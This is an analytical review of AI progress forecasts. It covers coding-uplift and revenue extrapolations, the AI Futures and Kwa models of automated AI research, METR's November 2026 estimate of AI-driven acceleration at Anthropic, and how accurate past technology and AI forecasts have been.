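Each month added to the doubling time delays AC by more than four months. The present uplift matters most when it is low. Lowering it from 1.2x to 1.04x cuts (uplift − 1) to a fifth and delays AC by almost a year.

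The model is less sensitive to the level chosen for the milestone. Using 32x, the median from the full AI Futures Model, moves the date by less than four months (last row). Faster-than-exponential growth also matters less, because only about four doublings remain instead of nine. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AC would arrive about three months sooner. Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's date, because he relied mainly on the full model, in which AI also speeds up AI research.

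### How much AI speeds up engineers

Kokotajlo's figure of 2x lies between two very different kinds of evidence. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The study also preceded several months of rapid improvement in coding agents. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

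When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April, the geometric mean of their estimates was 4x. This is probably too high. It is hard to judge how long work would have taken without help, and people who build a product may view it favourably. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That estimate covers all labour in AI research, so the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

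The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. But Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and adjusting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

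If staff had always exaggerated (uplift − 1) by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, but it would be too short if they exaggerated more as the models improved. The result also depends heavily on the small starting figure. If uplift had really started at 1.5x, (uplift − 1) would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months.

Later reports from Anthropic are even harder to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's best internal model said in the autumn that it made them about 12 times as productive. With a present uplift of 12x and a five-month doubling time, the formula would put AC four months away. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little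 effort into them and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company equally. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for an experiment to finish. METR estimated that Anthropic as a whole was progressing about twice as fast as before.

Analysts can also look at finished work. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or different things.

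A survey question in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is similar to the definition of AC. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. A company with AC would give up all of its software engineers to keep it.

### Revenue

Revenue is easier to check than uplift, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how work would have gone without AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion on that measure by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

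In August the team compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed a company's revenue just after it built AC. They expected revenue growth to slow and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If AC corresponded to 100 times today's revenue, a company would reach that level in two years with tenfold annual growth and in almost three with fivefold growth.

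The weak point is again the choice of revenue level to represent the milestone. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells to customers instead of using for research. A company could also reach the milestone without any jump in sales if it kept an AC to itself at first.

Kokotajlo estimated the inputs for all three measures and got similar dates for AC. He took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he chose every set of inputs and already had a view about the date. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced the estimates. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

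### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Nathan Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people who timed the tasks were a small and biased sample. If they were slow, every time horizon is too long, but the doubling time is unaffected unless they were especially slow on the long tasks.

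High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work either. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap between agents' horizons on tests and on real work, using OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own agents perform. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores, on METR's scale, were 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon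 grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicted. If so, the trend overstates how fast agents are improving as well as how capable they are.

OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Unless researchers had started giving them easier work, the length of task they could finish at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

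Agents at OpenAI are therefore improving quickly on long tasks while still failing at many short ones. Which matters more for AC depends on whether agents can fix their own failures. If an agent can check its work and try again cheaply, a 50% success rate may be enough for a company to do without engineers. If people have to find and repair the failures, the company will still need engineers until agents are much more reliable.

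## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasts that extend past trends may underestimate future progress if AI starts to do AI research, because each new model would help to build the next one sooner. Some forecasters try to capture this effect by simulating the causes of progress. They write equations for how researchers, computing power and AI assistance produce better AI, and use them to calculate how quickly AI would improve.

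### From the brain to the research lab

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain. Her comparisons ranged from the computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation performed over all of evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for the same performance. Her median date was 2050.

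A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on where Cotra's forecast went wrong. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over ten years, the lower rate compounds to a 14-fold gain and the higher one to a 59,000-fold gain. Her 30% estimate came mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition task.

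In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's method for estimating the computation required and added the effect of AI doing AI research. His model divides research on software and chips into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson estimated how much more of it AI would need to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. In the model, a smaller gap makes the transition more sudden.

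Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that launched the AI Futures Project's current model, computing power and algorithms both improved faster after that than he expected. With updated data, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's inputs went out of date much faster than its structure, which later models largely kept.

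### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used METR's time horizons, rather than the brain, as its reference point. In one of its two methods, Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each chose the length of task that an AI would have to complete with 80% reliability to be a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic six weeks. They projected when AI would reach that length, then made the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

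In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, meaning faster than exponentially. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about as much to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, that curve is

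horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The bracket shrinks to zero after 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value. As titotal pointed out, an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years. Another reader ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

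The 10% figure therefore strongly influenced the forecast, yet the authors had given it no uncertainty range and little justification. They argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted this for language models, which have plenty of examples of short tasks to learn from but far fewer of year-long projects.

titotal also found little testing of the model against data. The authors had set the starting horizon and doubling time to recent values instead of fitting the curve to METR's whole record, so a temporary burst of progress would become a permanent trend. One of their arguments for superexponential growth even pointed the other way. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer for release, progress between the older and newer ones had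 taken more time than their release dates implied, and recent growth was slower than it looked.

The team had also wrongly used a curve of rising time horizons to illustrate its forecast, when the model had not generated that curve. The team accepted this correction. Lifland, who had checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, also agreed to remove the argument about release dates, and an updated version of the model gave the 10% figure a range. He still disagreed with titotal about method.

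The forecast's best argument for superexponential growth is that the horizon must eventually become infinite if AI can match people at tasks of every length. This argument doesn't establish when the curve bends upwards or how sharply, and the forecast depended on both.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model that replaced it in December 2025 simulates AI research from the present until well past superintelligence. Users supply projections of computing power and the number of human researchers, and estimates of how productive each is. The program runs many simulations, each time drawing new values from the ranges the forecaster considers plausible. The spread of dates across these runs is the forecast. Some of the values are based on data, and the team describes the others as intuitive guesses.

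In simplified form, three equations hold the model together:

E = C × S

R = T × X

growth rate of S = R / S^β

E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency. R is research effort, the product of research taste (T) and the number of experiments the company can run (X). The last equation describes how research effort improves software. The exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find. As software improves, the company needs more effort for the same percentage gain.

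Automated coding raises X because researchers can set up experiments faster. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve's default ceiling is 105%, so that it crosses 100% at an attainable level of effective compute, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% people would always have some coding left to do. The team first used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs, and in August 2026 added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

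X also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Faster coding can't fully make up for a lack of chips, so each further improvement in coding helps less. Improvements in T partly get around this limit, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same experiments. Lifland and Kokotajlo both estimate that the best human researchers have about four times the taste of the median researcher on this scale.

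The equations form a loop. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste. Both increase research effort, which improves the software again. Before AC, the loop works mainly through coding. Between AC and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), taste becomes the main constraint. After SAR, the AI can do the whole research process without people.

Whether progress then explodes depends on how quickly the AI's taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of experiments is fixed and each doubling of software efficiency takes 40% more research effort than the last. If each doubling also improves the AI's taste by 60%, the next one takes 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.5 and 9.2 months. If taste improves by only 20% per doubling, they take 14 and 16.3 months. The AI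 Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, and it occurred in 38% of runs with Lifland's original settings. Some of the other runs also reached superintelligence quickly, helped by growth in computing power.

The forecasters adjust the results for what the model omits. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's settings gave a 43% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years, but he estimated 60%, largely because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He pushed his date for AC back from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project fixed one omission by changing the model so that a company must train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. The change made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

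### A run that can be traced by hand

The full model has 33 parameters, too many to follow on paper. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduced it to eight. His version leaves out research taste as a separate skill and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the work. Human researchers concentrate on whatever remains, so if AI does a share f of the tasks, human labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. At 50% automation it goes twice as far, and at 90% ten times. The share grows according to

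f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

where H is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks and v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI.

Take values from within Kwa's ranges. AI does a third of the tasks in January 2026, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If v is one third, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks multiplies by the cube root of 13, about 2.35, every year. It starts at 0.5 and goes to 1.18, 2.76 and so on:

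| Date | Tasks automated | Human labour goes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 33% | 1.5 times as far |
| January 2027 | 54% | 2.2 times |
| January 2028 | 73% | 3.8 times |
| January 2029 | 87% | 7.5 times |
| January 2030 | 94% | 16 times |
| January 2031 | 97% | 37 times |
| March 2032 | 99% | 100 times |

The table holds the growth of effective compute constant to keep the arithmetic simple. In Kwa's model, automation feeds back into it through

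research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. A value of 0.225 for α is near the middle of his range. Between January 2026 and January 2029, automation makes labour go five times as far, but this raises research output by only 44%, since 5^0.225 is 1.44. The rest of the work is waiting for experiments to run. In the full simulation, this boost competes with ideas getting harder to find and with a slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2029.

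Kwa's median date for 99% automation was in 2032, close to the hand calculation. He chose cautious assumptions, including no superexponential growth, so his result suggests that AI could take over nearly all AI research within about six years even without the more dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model. But he spent only about 15 hours on the work and called the input values educated guesses. The date was most sensitive to v and β.

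METR's note also identifies a weakness carried over into the AI Futures Model. Changing the assumption about how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. This is the assumption that titotal had criticized. Using uplift instead, as the team began to do in August, reduces the problem.

When a reader asked about the new model, titotal replied that it still needed checking against real data. Kwa had wanted to run his own model on the years before 2026 and compare the results with what happened, but thought this probably wasn't feasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there are almost no past examples of the effect the model is meant to predict.

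### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

The December 2025 model initially moved the team's dates later. With median settings, the older model had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted 2032. The AI Futures Project said its forecast for full coding automation had moved about three to five years later. Much of the shift came from expecting less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated, and changes to the model mattered more than new evidence about AI.

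During 2026 the dates came forward again. These are the forecasters' overall medians for AC, after their adjustments to the model's results:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change mostly to faster progress in agentic coding. They had assumed time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR enlarged its test and measured newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for AC, which brought his date forward further.

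The August changes were smaller, although the team had rebuilt much of the method for predicting AC. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research; Kokotajlo already used 3. Brendan Halstead, in his first published forecast, gave a median of January 2029 for AC. He cited preliminary P-Zero results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He warned that the model's projections of computing power dated from the previous December and might miss above-trend progress in 2026.

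### METR's look inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimate was forecasters' first detailed outside measurement of the feedback loop inside a leading company. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, and staff surveys, and had conducted about 15 interviews.

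Their main public evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. The Indian Express reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely.

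METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that messier abilities are improving at the same rate. It is therefore compatible with Naam's finding that agents' performance on real research work has grown more slowly than test results imply.

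To find the cause of the acceleration, METR first ruled out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Most of this contribution still came from AI assisting people, but there were some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in, and it was not confident in its latest view.

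Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team did not entirely agree.

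Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

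Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic as saying that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Other critics questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but the companies control its access.

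KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that METR was not simply repeating the company's public position. The published scores suggest that progress became faster, and the redactions don't undermine them. But because of the redactions, readers must rely heavily on METR's word for why progress became faster, and especially for how much AI contributed. A forecast of the feedback loop needs to know AI's share, because a speed-up from a one-off breakthrough would not build on itself.

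### Keeping the runs that matched

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly the original pace of 1 plus 0.72, which is 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress this much about five months later.

Raising research output by 70% takes much more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. With the value of α used above, AI would have to make labour more than ten times as productive, because 10.6^0.225 is 1.7. The hand-traced run reaches that point in mid-2029, whereas METR's estimate put a speed-up of this size in autumn 2026.

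In August, the AI Futures Model also put a low probability on a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November: less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team. The team had lengthened its timelines the previous December, largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation. If METR is right, that correction was too large.

The forecasters did not have time to build a new model, so they filtered the old one's runs. If fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs show a large enough speed-up in November 2026, an analyst can discard the runs that don't match METR's figure and look at what happens next in the rest. The model's settings don't change, but combinations of settings that produce early acceleration get much more weight. The median date for SAR in the matching runs was February 2027.

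The date is so early partly because those runs assume that AI already has fairly good research taste. In the median run, its taste had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. AI therefore only has to improve from the level of a median researcher to that of a top one, while automation speeds up progress further.

The team compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for SAR |
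|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

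Extending the trend in research taste gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. These dates are later than the filtered model's because the calculation usually starts from a lower level of taste and keeps the recent pace of progress constant. The forecasts from task automation and staff uplift also leave out further acceleration from automation. The staff estimates may be too high, though, which would make even mid-2028 too early. For uplift per index point, the July date depends on AI having given no meaningful help a year earlier, and the December date depends on the staff estimates being accurate.

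The team also tried requiring runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. This gave later dates for SAR, because AI's contribution grew more slowly between May and November than in most runs selected on the November figure alone. The later dates are a reason to treat February 2027 as an early estimate.

Filtering also has a more general problem when the model gave the observation a very low probability, because filtering can only select among explanations the model already contains. If Anthropic sped up for some other reason, the surviving runs will tend to be ones with the wrong cause, such as unusually good research taste, and their forecasts will project its effects forward. Taste looks high on P-Zero's checkable tasks but low in METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations.

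The result also depends on how much the overall pace has increased. If Anthropic's true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only 1.24x. At the top of the range, it is 2.6x. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, which roughly matches the low case.

Lifland and colleagues considered whether the original model had the wrong settings or the wrong structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of the main problems they suspected was how the model treats coding as AI approaches AC. If the settings were wrong, the filtered runs are a reasonable guide to what comes next, but if the structure was wrong, those runs could be misleading even though they match the present.

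The team's overall forecast of SAR in 2027 was a large change even for Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, who in August had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Most of the simpler methods also point to the second half of 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend on the filtered model being right. But several of those methods rely on the same few data sources from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be.

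## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

It is too early to judge forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but many narrower forecasts can now be checked. Since 2021, most groups of forecasters have underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. They have both overestimated and underestimated AI's economic and social effects. Older predictions of human-level AI, by contrast, have so far erred by being too early.

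### Long-range technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had the list graded for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts each rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

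Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. The phrasing may be loose, but they also gave odds ranging from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 (a probability of 83%) for a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Muehlhauser infers that they rated the main 100 higher still. Someone who gave each of the 100 a 90% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

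About 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. That would be encouraging for people who forecast AI progress by extending trends. But it is easier to foresee that businesses will use computers widely than what the computers will be able to do.

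An earlier review, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), had similar results. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened, and fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists in a technology predicted it no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of new technologies were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves.

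### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Of 95 predictions going back to the 1950s, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. A forecast of that length makes the subject seem important now, but the forecaster can retire before anyone is able to check it. The data did not support a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

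Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", work that mainly needs labour and money, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a solution was not imminent, but thought any estimate would need very wide error bars.

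The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The analysis had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on something like a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

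Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of those from researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

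Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, all by being too early. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because no prediction can be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive by 1990 has already failed, while a prediction of 2090 may also be wrong but can't yet be proved so.

Missing information also makes old forecasts hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for records of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, because a government may have stopped collecting the relevant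 figures by the forecast date.

Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check the results. Unless their forecasts are compared with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy.

Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, begun in the 1980s, avoid most of these problems. Some of his questions were about events 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the study.

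### Early tests on AI milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

Forecasts made a few years later were less accurate. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts did not tend to be too high or too low, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies, although chance could explain that.

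The results suggest that AI was improving quickly on tests while its wider importance lagged behind, but some of the questions measured that importance poorly. One series tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations and in some cases lacked the chips used for AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. The crowd also did only a little better than a forecast that treated every allowed value as equally likely, and despite prize money, it did worse on these questions than on Metaculus questions in general.

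In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, reports that scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected. Steinhardt repeated the contest a year later, and the forecasters underestimated progress again. AI experts underestimated it by even more.

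### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test that includes both superforecasters and specialists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

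By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Four of the AI questions concerned the three benchmarks below and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

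| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' better result on AI may reflect a tendency to expect faster technological progress rather than a better understanding of AI. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on climate technology, where they did worse because progress was slower than both groups expected. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters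 expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

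Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have slightly beaten the no-change method, but there was no sign that it beat trend extension.

Much of this comes from the choice of questions. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or about quantities that change slowly. A method that always predicts no change does well on such questions but would have been badly wrong about the olympiad gold. The result is a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting AI, but it does not show that judgement adds nothing.

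The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy to judge whose views on long-range risk to trust, as it had hoped to do. Part of the reason is that superforecasters and experts often gave similar answers to the short-range questions even when they disagreed strongly about extinction, so the outcomes could not favour either group. The institute's plan to see what else LEAP's most accurate panelists believe may have the same problem.

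### One-year forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the 421 responses together. The respondents were unusually convinced that AI would be important. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, typically for five years or less.

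| Measure | When forecasting began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
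| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The OSWorld forecast looked closer at first, but a later correction raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened. This may have helped the forecasters, because a rise to 40% is much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%.

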